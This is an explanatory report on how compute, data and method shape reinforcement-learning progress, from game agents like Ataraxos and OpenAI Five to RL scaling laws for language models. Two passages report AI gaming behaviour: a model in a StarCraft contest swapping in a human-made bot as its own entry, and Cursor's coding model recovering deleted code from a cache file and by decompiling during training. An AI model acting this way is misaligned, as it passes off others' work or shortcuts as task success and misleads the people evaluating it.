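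Hand-designed rewards for gaining land and armies gave agents a lead of about 150 Elo points after a day of training. After two days the lead had shrunk to about 90, and two of the four pairs of runs were level. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as many frames, and Straka and colleagues suspect the lead would have shrunk further by then. The team still needed some human knowledge. A new agent almost never finds the enemy base by chance, so they started with the bases a few squares apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved.

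The final run used only about a fifth of the roughly 3,500 GPU-hours that Straka and colleagues list for their experiments. The $8,000 figure for Ataraxos and the estimate for DeepNash also cover only the final training. These totals are fair to compare with each other, but a team that first had to find a working training method would need a larger budget.

### Chess and Go

In board games, small teams could start from AlphaZero's published method. The best-known example is KataGo, a Go program from 2019. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) reports that KataGo greatly reduced the compute the method requires by changing the search, the training and the network. One change was to mix fast searches with full ones during self-play. Fast searches let the program finish more games and so provide more results to learn from, while full searches give the network better moves to imitate.

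Braun applied some of these ideas to chess, using one computer with eight GPUs for two and a half days. The agent played 3.25 million games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million. Braun estimates that self-play took 100 billion simulations, while AlphaZero's chess training would have taken about 2.8 trillion at 800 simulations a move and 80 moves a game. By that count, Braun's run used about 1/28 as many simulations.

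The resulting program is strong but has not matched AlphaZero. It reached a rating of 3,251, well above the best human ratings of just under 2,900, though the two scales differ. Braun measured the rating against Stockfish 13 limited to 200,000 positions a move, a much easier test than a match at full strength. The older Stockfish that played AlphaZero in 2017 examined about 70 million positions a second.

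Most of the chess program's skill also depends on searching during play. Its rating was only 1,658 when it chose moves directly from the network, 2,925 with 1,000 searches per move, and 3,251 with 100,000. Jones had found in Hex that more search can replace some training, and this program relies heavily on this substitution. Even with 100,000 searches, a move takes less than five seconds.

Braun's training program used each new position up to four times, whereas OpenAI Five learned much more slowly when it used its data even two or three times. This is probably partly because AlphaZero's method teaches the network to predict moves chosen by a search, and those moves remain useful examples for a while after the network has changed. Braun tested many changes but did not measure how much each contributed to the final rating, so the result doesn't show which of them saved the compute.

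### Chips, simulators and algorithms

Sokota and colleagues' figures allow a rough breakdown of the 500-fold difference in cost between DeepNash and Ataraxos. Their cost estimates imply about $2 an hour for one of DeepNash's TPUs and $2.60 for an H100. The H100 is rated at about 990 trillion operations a second, eight times the TPU's 123 trillion, so the same arithmetic cost about a sixth as much. Ataraxos also played 1/34 as many games as DeepNash. Together, these two differences account for a factor of about 200, which leaves a factor of two to three for using less computing per game.

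The reduction in games is the largest of the three factors and comes mainly from better algorithms. It understates the improvement, since Ataraxos also ended up stronger. The factor for computing per game combines the effects of the simulator, the filter and other software changes, which the published figures do not separate. Rated speeds are only a guide to what the chips achieved, so parts of this breakdown could easily be off by a factor of two.

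Sokota and colleagues designed their simulator to run about 10 million moves a second on one GPU. At that speed, each of the 16 GPUs could simulate its share of the run's 208 billion moves in about 22 minutes, so making the simulator even faster would save almost no computing time. The savings would also have been limited in Dota 2, where simulation accounted for about 30% of OpenAI Five's cost. A free simulator could have reduced the total by at most that much if nothing else had changed.

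Fast simulators probably matter more for who can do the research. Sokota and colleagues wrote theirs so the project could run on modest academic hardware, and Straka could replace several servers with part of a GPU. Quick runs also let a small team test more ideas, some of which reduce the number of games needed.

Straka sees the Generals.io result as a victory for computation over hand-crafted knowledge. The agent improved with far more experience, which also made several hand-designed aids unnecessary. But much of that experience became available because someone rewrote the simulator. That took skill in GPU programming more than money, and it avoided a good deal of spending on compute.

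### Did later teams have an easier job?

A team that knows a goal is reachable can commit to one approach and copy what worked before. Braun had this advantage in full and could follow both AlphaZero and KataGo. Straka and colleagues copied the filter, the parameter averaging, and the limit of 0.267 on the size of gradients from Ataraxos.

The objection is weaker for Stratego, because no earlier program had beaten the best players and the best-funded attempt had failed. Sokota and colleagues did benefit from DeepMind's published work and from years of other research on games with hidden information, including their own. The $8,000 does not include the money and time spent on that research. But much of that research was theory and small experiments, so this history does not suggest that someone had to spend millions on Stratego first.

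A more serious objection is that the games differ in difficulty. Straka and colleagues acknowledge that Generals.io, unlike StarCraft II or Dota 2, is light enough to train an agent on a single GPU. Self-play games last about 730 turns in Generals.io and about 1,300 moves for Ataraxos, compared with 20,000 steps in Dota 2. Hilton and colleagues' experiments suggest that agents need more experience when rewards are delayed longer.

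The systems differ even more in simulation. OpenAI Five played 250 years of Dota 2 a day, or about 690,000 steps a second, which at times took more than 100,000 CPU cores. One H200 can simulate over 60 times as many frames of Generals.io per second. The rules of Generals.io and Stratego are short enough for a small team to reimplement in full, while Dota 2 is far larger and keeps changing.

In *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop*, Voss (2026) reported that a Reddit user called ToraxXx had used a single desktop computer to train an agent for the commercial strategy game Warcraft III. The agent won 90% of its games against the game's hardest built-in opponent, which sees the whole map and collects double income. ToraxXx announced the result on October 18, 2026, and credited it partly to work on making the game run faster.

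Beating the built-in opponent is a much lower standard than beating professionals. During training, the system adjusted that opponent's income to keep the agent winning about half its games, so the agent trained against the same kind of opponent it faced in the test. TNW had already reported a similar result, in which two Tencent agents trained on a single GPU beat StarCraft II's built-in opponent at its hardest setting, on one map and with one race.

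Other StarCraft II projects give a better idea of how much computation professional-level play requires. *Applying Supervised And Reinforcement Learning Methods To Create Neural-network-based Agents* describes an agent that can be trained on one consumer PC to play the full two-player game, but its author says it is far behind the large-scale systems. *SCC* (2020) describes StarCraft Commander, which beat grandmaster-level players in test matches and top professionals at a live event. Its developers report using an order of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar. They did this only about a year after AlphaStar, so most of the saving must have come from better methods, not cheaper chips.

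StarCraft Commander beat professionals using less compute than AlphaStar, but more than the Stratego system Ataraxos. If it used a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for AlphaStar, its training took about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Ataraxos's main run took about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>, assuming that its GPUs ran at a third of their rated speed. On the same assumption, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would take one H100 about 8,400 hours and cost about $20,000 at 2025 prices, plus the cost of CPUs to run the game. Like AlphaStar, StarCraft Commander learned from human games, so its budget does not show how much compute training from random play would need.

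For Dota 2, even Rerun, the smaller of OpenAI's two long runs, used about a thousand GPUs. The methods that worked in Stratego and Generals.io might reduce that further, since OpenAI did not have the filter or the matched schedules. Whether they would save as much in a game fifteen times longer is unknown, and anyone testing them would have to pay to run the slow simulator or build a faster one.

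## How much experience agents need compared with people

Ataraxos learned Stratego from about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash, but it still played 163 million. A person who played 20 games a day for fifty years would play 365,000. Agents that start from random play need far more experience than people do. This matters little in a game that runs on cheap processors, but it can rule the method out on a physical robot.

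### How many careers of Dota 2?

In The Verge's *AI bots trained for 180 years a day to beat humans* (June 2018), Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, assumed that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours of play to become a professional, and concluded that the agents played "100 human lifetimes of experience every single day". 180 years is 1.58 million hours, 79 to 131 times as long as he assumed one person needs, so by a lifetime he must have meant the practice it takes to turn professional.

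The same arithmetic works for the whole project, but the answer depends on what one counts.

| Play counted | Hours | Multiple of 12,000 to 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, each game once | 394 million | 20,000 to 33,000 |
| OpenAI Five, each of the five heroes separately | 2.0 billion | 99,000 to 164,000 |
| Rerun, each game once | about 79 million | 3,900 to 6,600 |

The Register counted the heroes separately, which is reasonable because the network learned from all five in every game, while a person plays only one.

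All these ratios rest on Brockman's range, which he supposed in round numbers and did not measure. They also leave out everything a person learned before starting the game. A new player can already see, read, recognise a map and guess that a low health bar is bad, and can ask a friend or watch a professional. OpenAI Five had to discover that walking towards the enemy was worth doing. Counting ordinary life experience, at least in hours, does not come close to closing the gap. If we credit the human player with every waking hour up to the age of 18, about 105,000 hours, on top of the practice, OpenAI Five's 394 million hours are still more than 3,000 times as many.

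The agent's experience was also very cheap. If the final run cost between $8 million and $25 million, as estimated earlier from cloud prices, each hour of Dota cost between two and six cents. OpenAI therefore had little reason to use less experience, though when it retired the agent, it named reducing the amount as a next challenge for RL.

### People and agents on unfamiliar games

Controlled comparisons give people and agents the same game and record how each improves. Most use Atari games, simple 1980s video games that became a standard test after DeepMind's DQN agent learned dozens of them from the screen image. Brenden Lake and colleagues pointed out in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that DQN had trained for about 924 hours on each game, almost 500 times as long as the professional tester it was compared with. On Frostbite, in which the player jumps between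 ice floes to build an igloo, DQN still scored less than a tenth as much as the tester.

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recorded how people learn such games. They recruited people online to play a game they had never tried for at least 15 minutes, and told them only which keys to use. The comparison agent was DDQN, an improved version of DQN, scored after 46, 115 and 920 hours of play. The four games included two in which people outscore the fully trained agent (Frostbite and Venture) and two in which the agent outscores people (Amidar and Stargunner). Frostbite had 71 players, and the other games had 18 or 19 each.

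People beat random play within the first minute. Within a few minutes they had passed the agent's 115-hour score in all four games, and in Frostbite and Venture they had also passed its 920-hour score. In three of the games they reached the level of DeepMind's tester within the 15 minutes. The charts plot each person's best score so far, which slightly overstates human performance, but a lucky game cannot explain a gap between minutes and hundreds of hours.

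The team then asked what people were bringing to Frostbite. They blurred the animals for one group, gave another the original instruction manual, and showed a third a video, under a minute and a half long, of somebody playing well. Average scores in the first game were:

- 356 for ordinary players
- 417 with the animals blurred, which is not a significant difference
- 1,144 after the video
- 1,848 after the manual

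Knowing that a shape was a fish apparently didn't help players, since a fish could just as easily be food as a threat. Reading a page of instructions helped about as much as five minutes of play. But broader knowledge matters a great deal. When other researchers altered a game so that players could no longer rely on some of this knowledge, such as the importance of objects, people took over 20 minutes to finish it instead of two.

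Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, extended the comparison to 300 people and 90 games, simpler than Atari but often with rewards that are hard to find. They defined learning efficiency as

κ = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90 games, more than 1,000 times on 45 and more than 10,000 times on 22. The formula for efficiency, κ, counts completed levels twice, so failing to complete levels lowers the score sharply. In the game Bait, for example, a typical person clears all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to clear two and never cleared the rest. Its κ is therefore about 1,600 times lower, with a factor of 250 coming from the number of steps. The comparison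 also puts DDQN at a disadvantage because people usually finish within 1,000 actions, when an agent of this kind is still choosing actions at random.

The same team built an agent, EMPA, that starts with some of the knowledge people seem to have. EMPA assumes that the world consists of objects of different types, that things happen when objects touch, and that some events win or lose the game. It keeps the set of rules that best explains what it has seen, deliberately bumps into kinds of object it hasn't tried, and plans ahead by simulating the rules it has inferred. EMPA came within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and did better than people on about two-thirds. It failed badly on many of the games when the team replaced its purposeful exploration with random exploration.

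This is good evidence that prior knowledge explains most of the gap on these games, but much weaker evidence that adding such knowledge would close the gap elsewhere. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, while DDQN received only the screen. EMPA also searched for rules in the same language in which all 90 games were written, so the correct rules were always among the candidates, even though there were more than 10<sup>37</sup> possible games.

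### Human level in two hours

The Atari 100k test measures how well an agent can play after 100,000 actions. At four frames an action and 60 frames a second, this is about 1 hour 50 minutes of play, close to the two hours of practice that DeepMind's human tester had. The test uses 26 games, with a separate agent for each, and reports scores on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%.

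EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues published in 2021, was the first agent to pass the tester on average, with a median of 109% and a mean of 194%. It builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans ahead like AlphaZero but has to learn the rules for itself. MuZero's network compresses the screen into a list of numbers, predicts how an action will change that list and what reward will follow, and then searches through imagined futures before it acts. With two hours of play the predictions are poor, because rewards are rare and give the network little to learn from. Ye and colleagues made three changes:

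- After each action, the network compares the state it predicted with its encoding of the screen that actually appeared. Every frame then provides a lesson, whether or not the agent scored.
- The network predicts the total reward over the next few steps, which is easier than predicting the exact frame in which a point will arrive.
- When training on old play, the system relies less on what the outdated policy went on to do and uses its current model to work out what would probably have followed.

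The last change deals with stale data, which made data reuse so harmful for OpenAI Five. Ye and colleagues report that EfficientZero played about as well as DQN with 1/500 as much experience.

In 2023, Max Schwarzer and colleagues introduced BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), which reached a similar score without planning, mostly by learning more from each stored frame. BBF updated its network eight times per action, 32 times as often as DQN, which had updated once every four actions. Updating this often on so little data normally makes a network fit its early experience and stop learning. To prevent this, BBF regularly moved part of the network back towards random values and retrained it on the stored play. With these partial resets, a much larger network helped, although larger networks had tended to do worse on so little data.

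Both systems use more computation to reduce the experience they need, either by planning or by training repeatedly on the same frames. They narrow the gap with people on Atari by a factor of several hundred, but "human level" here means the score of one tester after two hours of practice, and volunteers needed only 15 minutes to match it in most of the games they played. An agent can also average well across 26 games while playing several of them badly. The agents' two-hour limit also excludes the many trial runs that developers used to choose the settings, often on the same games.

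### How quickly sample efficiency improved

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used training curves from published papers to measure how quickly sample efficiency improved. It defined sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of frames an algorithm needs to reach a fixed score. On the full set of 57 Atari games, the best sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score chosen. In simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the agent received exact positions and every 4 to 9 months when it worked from images.

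EfficientZero suggests that sample efficiency kept improving at a similar pace for some time. The 500-fold reduction in experience between DQN's publication in February 2015 and EfficientZero's in late 2021 amounts to nine doublings of efficiency in 80 months, or one about every nine months, though on the smaller set of games. Such trends cannot continue indefinitely. Dorner calculated that if the fastest one continued, an agent would learn to walk from a single frame within six and a half years.

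Over the same period, the largest amount of play used per Atari game rose from 200 million frames (39 days) in 2015 to 90 billion (nearly 48 years), doubling about every seven months. Training still got faster. DQN took nine and a half days to train on 200 million frames, while MuZero took 12 hours to train on 20 billion. Dorner compared record scores with and without a limit of 200 million frames and found that those without the limit grew about twice as fast. This suggests that about half the progress came from more play and the rest from better algorithms and more computation per frame, though there were too few records for a precise estimate.

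Some of the saving was already possible with existing algorithms. Two of the strongest low-data results of 2019 came from Rainbow, a 2017 algorithm, after researchers retuned it to update its network more often for each frame. This improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold but required up to 32 times as much computation per frame. Nobody had tuned it this way before because frames were easy to generate and researchers competed on final scores. The algorithms of the late 2010s therefore needed less experience than the large amounts used to train them suggest.

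### Learning from recordings

An agent can also learn through offline RL, which uses a fixed set of recordings instead of play. This suits tasks that people already do and can be recorded doing, and in which it would be unwise to let an untrained program experiment. However, the agent cannot try an action to see what happens. Dorner therefore expected offline methods to improve more slowly, since they cannot benefit from better exploration, one of the main sources of progress elsewhere.

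Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2025, gets around part of this problem by building its own simulator. Its task was to find diamonds in Minecraft, a game in which the player has to gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. A successful attempt can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three stages:

1. A large network watched about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and learned to predict the next images from the previous ones and the player's actions.
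2. The team extended the network to imitate the players' actions and to predict when they had completed a task, such as making a pickaxe.
3. The agent then practised by RL inside the learned simulator. The network imagined what each action would lead to and scored the result, with no contact with the real game.

When tested in Minecraft itself, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to get diamonds after learning only from recordings. An agent trained in a simulator learned from recordings can practise what the players did and variations on it, but the simulator has little basis for predicting the results of things nobody tried. Still, 2,500 hours is about fifteen weeks of continuous play, and it might be possible to collect that much from people operating a machine. The network also needed only about 100 hours of recordings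 with the players' keystrokes to learn what most actions do, and could learn the rest from video alone.

### Prior knowledge in place of play

The human comparisons suggest that an agent would need much less experience of a game if it started with a lot of prior knowledge, as large language models do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares that language model with about 500 members of the public. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, which runs the test and published the comparison, had expected people to keep their lead on this measure.

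The human baseline was fairly demanding, because it included only players who completed the level. But the result depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 98.6% at its highest effort setting with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one turn to the next, and 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes. Counting actions also leaves out the unlimited computation the model can do between moves. The better run cost about $17,000, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted. Much like EMPA, Astra wrote compact descriptions of the rules and planned with them, but nobody had supplied the language for those descriptions. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

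These figures, like those for people, leave out earlier learning. Astra trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the figures do not show that machines now learn more than people from less data. But the same training supports everything the model does, and each new game requires little additional experience.

StarCraft offers a more direct contrast with the large game projects. *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* (Kotzer, 2026) describes StarSkirmish, a fan-made contest in which language models write programs to play *StarCraft: Brood War*, the predecessor of AlphaStar's game. Each model has an hour to write a bot in C++. The bots all play the same race, Protoss, on one of three maps. They are ordinary code with explicit rules, and any skill they have comes from what the model already knows about programming and StarCraft and what the model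 learns from match results.

On October 2, 2026, Astra's bot kept losing to bots written by people. The model downloaded Stardust, a highly rated bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had created in 2020, and entered it in place of its own. Kai McPheeters, who runs the contest, removed the copy by restoring Astra's earlier code and let the model continue. A few hours later, he reported that Astra's bot could beat top-tier bots.

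The wins with Stardust don't count as Astra's. The later ones might, although restoring the code would not necessarily erase anything the model had learned from Stardust. All the opponents were programs, so the contest does not show how Astra's bot would do against a good human player or the professionals AlphaStar faced. Still, about a day's work produced a competitive bot, whereas each of AlphaStar's agents trained for 44 days and started from 971,000 recorded games. Much of what replaced that experience was knowledge other people had written down, and the use of Stardust was an extreme example.

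Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* reports that the model achieved a similar feat in a 3D puzzle game without a walkthrough. Portal came out in 2007 and guides to it are widely available online, so the model's training data may well have included the solutions.

### When experience is the scarce input

Experience is rarely the main limit where a fast and exact simulator exists. Dorner cites a 2019 system that generated a billion frames of a simulated 3D world for $25. At that price, it makes sense to use a method that wastes frames if it saves researchers' time, and the growth in the amount of Atari play used to train agents shows that researchers do this.

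Physical robots, unlike simulated games, can't run faster than real time. A thousand robots working without a break would need 45 years to collect as much experience as OpenAI Five, and nine to match Rerun. At an assumed $10 an hour for the robot, its repairs and someone to watch it, OpenAI Five's 394 million hours would cost about $3.9 billion. If EfficientZero's 500-fold saving carried over, the thousand robots would need only about a month. Sample efficiency therefore matters much more for robots than for games, though there is no evidence that EfficientZero's saving would carry over to such a long and complicated task.

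Mistakes also matter more in the physical world than in games. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, which is harmless in Frostbite but unacceptable in a moving car. Even a robot arm has to be reset after each failure, often by hand. Developers therefore try to do most of the training in simulation, as OpenAI did with its robotic hand, or have the agent learn first by imitating human operators. These methods reduce the need for real trials but don't eliminate it. Dorner points out that a simulator of the physical world has to be calibrated against real measurements, and that contact between objects is hard to model well.

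Researchers have favored benchmarks where data is easier to collect. Dorner found that a set of robotics benchmarks from 2018 had only 31 citations, and just one of the citing papers reported a result on them, while new Atari results appeared constantly. Convenience alone might explain this, but we would also expect it if the difficulty of collecting experience were holding back RL on physical machines.

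## Whether the pattern holds for reinforcement learning on language models

Developers now train leading language models partly by RL. The model attempts tasks such as solving maths problems or fixing software bugs, and an automatic grader scores each attempt. In a loop much like OpenAI Five's, some GPUs generate the attempts while others update the model. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, learned this way from maths and coding problems. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o1's successor, o3. The question of whether compute, data or skill limits RL therefore now applies to the most capable AI systems, and the answer from games may not hold for them.

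### What differs from games

AlphaZero started from random play, but a language model can already solve some of the tasks when RL begins, because it has been pretrained to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. At first, RL added little compute to pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

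Researchers disagree about how much RL adds to what a model already knows. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a 14-billion-parameter model before and after RL on maths. RL reduced the number of distinct approaches per question from an average of 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers after RL took an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16, though the original might have found some of these with more tries. RL most often raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in maths. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, RL raised the first share from 3.8% to 9.9% and the second from 34% to 51%. Much of the gain thus comes from making a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, so the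 pretrained model is an important input. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) found that a coding model that predicted text better after pretraining also did better after RL.

Playing a game generates as many positions as training needs, and the rules determine who won. But for a language model, someone has to build the tasks and their graders, and the model can learn to score well without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) gives two examples from Cursor, which trains its own coding model. Cursor made tasks by deleting a feature from a working program and asking the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct the interface of an outside library.

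The same amount of arithmetic also takes more machine time in RL, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5–20% of their rated speed in RL, compared with 15–35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of FLOPs takes twice as many GPU-hours in RL as in pretraining.

### Ceilings and speed

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how performance depends on RL compute. Even at the $2.60 an hour that Sokota and colleagues' figures imply for an older chip, that would cost over $1 million, so few university groups could repeat the study. Most of the runs trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems. After every 100 updates, the model tried 1,000 other problems 16 times each, and the team recorded the average pass rate. They fitted the results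 with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, and R<sub>0</sub> is the starting pass rate. A is the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

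Suppose B is 2. The run has made half its total gain at C<sub>mid</sub>, 80% at twice that compute, and 90% at three times. Another tenfold increase can then add at most the remaining 10%. With the same midpoint but a B of 1.77, a run needs about 3.5 times C<sub>mid</sub> to reach 90%. A lower B therefore slows the run without changing its final performance, whereas no amount of compute can make up for a lower A. The scaling laws for games had no term like A, since Elo has no upper limit until play is perfect.

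The team tested one design choice at a time. The table shows which ones raised the ceiling and which mainly changed the speed.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A newer loss, the formula that turns scores into parameter changes | Raised the ceiling by a large margin |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) instead of 14,000 | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
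| Larger batches | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A much larger model | Higher ceiling, and overtook the small model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Sending new parameters to the generating GPUs at once, so that machines wait less | Mostly speed |
| Different ways of normalizing the scores | Little difference |
| More attempts per problem, with fewer problems per batch | Little difference |

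More precise arithmetic can improve results substantially, even though it is an implementation detail. The GPUs that generate text and those that train the model run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same word. Because the loss depends on the ratio of those probabilities, small rounding errors distort every update.

The effect of dropping problems the model has already mastered is less clear. In the first tests it raised the ceiling, but the paper's summary lists the choice of problems among the factors that mainly affect speed. This discrepancy probably comes from a later set of tests, in which the team combined the best choices into one method, ScaleRL, and then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of these runs reached nearly the same ceiling, including the one without the extra precision. Several choices seem to correct overlapping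 weaknesses, so removing one does little harm while the others remain. The ceilings are also estimates from fitted curves, and three identical runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02.

ScaleRL combines only published components, yet its fitted ceiling was higher than those of the four established methods it was compared with. More compute would not have closed that gap, which is good evidence that skill can limit results separately from compute. But the team needed a lot of compute to learn which choices mattered, as OpenAI had with Dota 2. Some methods that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones, so a group that has only enough compute for short runs may pick the wrong method unless it fits the whole curve.

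### How well the curves predict

The largest test of the sigmoid law was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half, and the second half followed it closely. For the larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000. These extrapolations are short compared with the hundredfold one Zheng and colleagues attempted in games. The fit and the test also used the same kind of maths problems as the training.

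Cheng, Huang and colleagues set the sigmoid beside a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R<sub>0</sub> + B<sub>lin</sub> × log(C/C<sub>ref</sub>)

B<sub>lin</sub> is the slope and C<sub>ref</sub> is a reference amount of compute. One model trained on 48,000 maths problems, and another trained on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both laws were fitted to the first 200 updates. Training then continued up to the 350th update, which nearly doubled the compute.

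Up to update 200, both laws fitted so well that they were hard to tell apart, as expected, since the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. After that, the maths model stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on maths and code levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted. Extrapolating the straight line would therefore have overestimated what the second model gained from more training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also derived both laws from a simplified mathematical model of how RL shifts a language model between strategies, but only as approximations over a limited range.

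Predictions held up well on maths tests and less well on coding and planning. Doubling compute is a modest test, and two runs are too few to show whether the coding problems caused the levelling off. According to the same paper, Meta reports straight-line gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model. The model may have had no ceiling nearby, or Meta may have stopped before reaching it.

### Dividing a budget of attempts

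A laboratory can spend a larger RL budget on more problems, on more attempts at each problem or on more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the budget, counted in attempts, as

C = B<sub>p</sub> × n × M

where B<sub>p</sub> is the number of problems in each batch, n the number of attempts at each problem and M the number of updates. With 32 problems, 512 attempts and 100 updates, for example, the model makes about 1.6 million attempts. The team compared many such divisions in about 120,000 GPU-hours of training, on three models with four to eight billion parameters.

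The best number of attempts per problem, n, rose with the compute budget. Runs with few attempts improved quickly but then stalled, and runs with more attempts overtook them after a slower start. On easy problems, changing the number of problems per batch moved the results by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for changing n.

The team explains this as interference between problems during training, where an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another. After training on fairly easy problems, the model still failed some of them almost every time. More attempts at each problem made progress more even across problems. The extra attempts mostly taught the model to succeed every time on easy problems and helped it find a solution at all on hard ones.

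But raising n helped only up to a point. On 6,000 easy problems, the best value levelled off at 512, even though values up to 2,048 were tested. On 500 problems, it levelled off at 256, and with 512 attempts the model overfitted and did worse on new problems. The best value levelled off earlier on hard problems than on easy ones, since most of the extra attempts went to problems the model never solved. A larger compute budget therefore requires a larger set of suitable problems.

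### Training longer or thinking longer

Compute can also improve a language model's answers after training, by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning. Companies pay for this inference compute each time someone uses the model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, concluded in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that RL training needs about 10,000 times more compute to produce the same gain as 100 times more inference compute.

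His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a difficult school maths competition. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope is roughly half as steep, so the gain that took 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. In a later chart covering the training of both o1 and o3, the score rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

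The 10,000 figure is rounded. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times more compute, and the later chart gives about 7,400 times. Ord also compared models at different lengths of reasoning. o3, with ten times o1's RL compute, matched o1's results with a third as many tokens, which fits the rule. GPT-5 needed a third as many tokens as o3, but OpenAI has not said how much RL compute it used for GPT-5, so that comparison cannot test the rule.

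Ord argues that RL seemed to improve models with little extra compute only because it started so small. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of about 9%. Once RL takes as much as pretraining, the same step raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5, from 10 or 100 times more RL, and then an end to gains that take little extra compute.

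Ord also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. This assumes a second conversion rate, that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference, for which Ord cites Jones's work on Hex, among other evidence. But in Hex, ten times the training replaced about 15 times the search, so 100 times would replace about 225 times. Ord's method squares this factor, which gives about 50,000 instead of the million he gets from 1,000. Small changes in the conversion rates therefore change the estimate greatly, and neither number comes from a direct measurement of language models.

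Ord's earlier essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, pointed out that pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every word, while in RL a model may write thousands of words to earn a single score. This inefficiency could explain RL's slow improvement only if it grows during training, as it would if the answers got longer. A constant inefficiency would shift RL's curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without flattening it. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of updates, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates. That could account for a slope half as steep, though the argument is rough and developers can limit answer length.

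### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of the argument. For tasks that a model can already solve with enough reasoning, more inference often seems to be a cheaper way to improve than more RL. Epoch adds that RL lets models do some tasks that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference. Comparing the slopes on a task where both methods improve performance leaves out this benefit.

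Epoch AI also considers the data limited, and it objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis. That objection is weaker than it looks, because Ord's paper includes a version of the chart that shows relative amounts of compute. But the slopes are still based on a few data points from one company, mostly on one kind of test.

The more important objection is that the slope depends on the training method. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, an older and widely used method, though at far lower compute than o1 or o3. Under the sigmoid law with B = 2, a run also climbs steeply, going from 20% to 80% of its possible gain on only four times the compute. OpenAI's early slope is therefore not a fixed property of RL, though this does not show that RL needs little compute in general, because the possible gain may be small and the curve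 flattens soon afterwards. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was such a small part of training costs.

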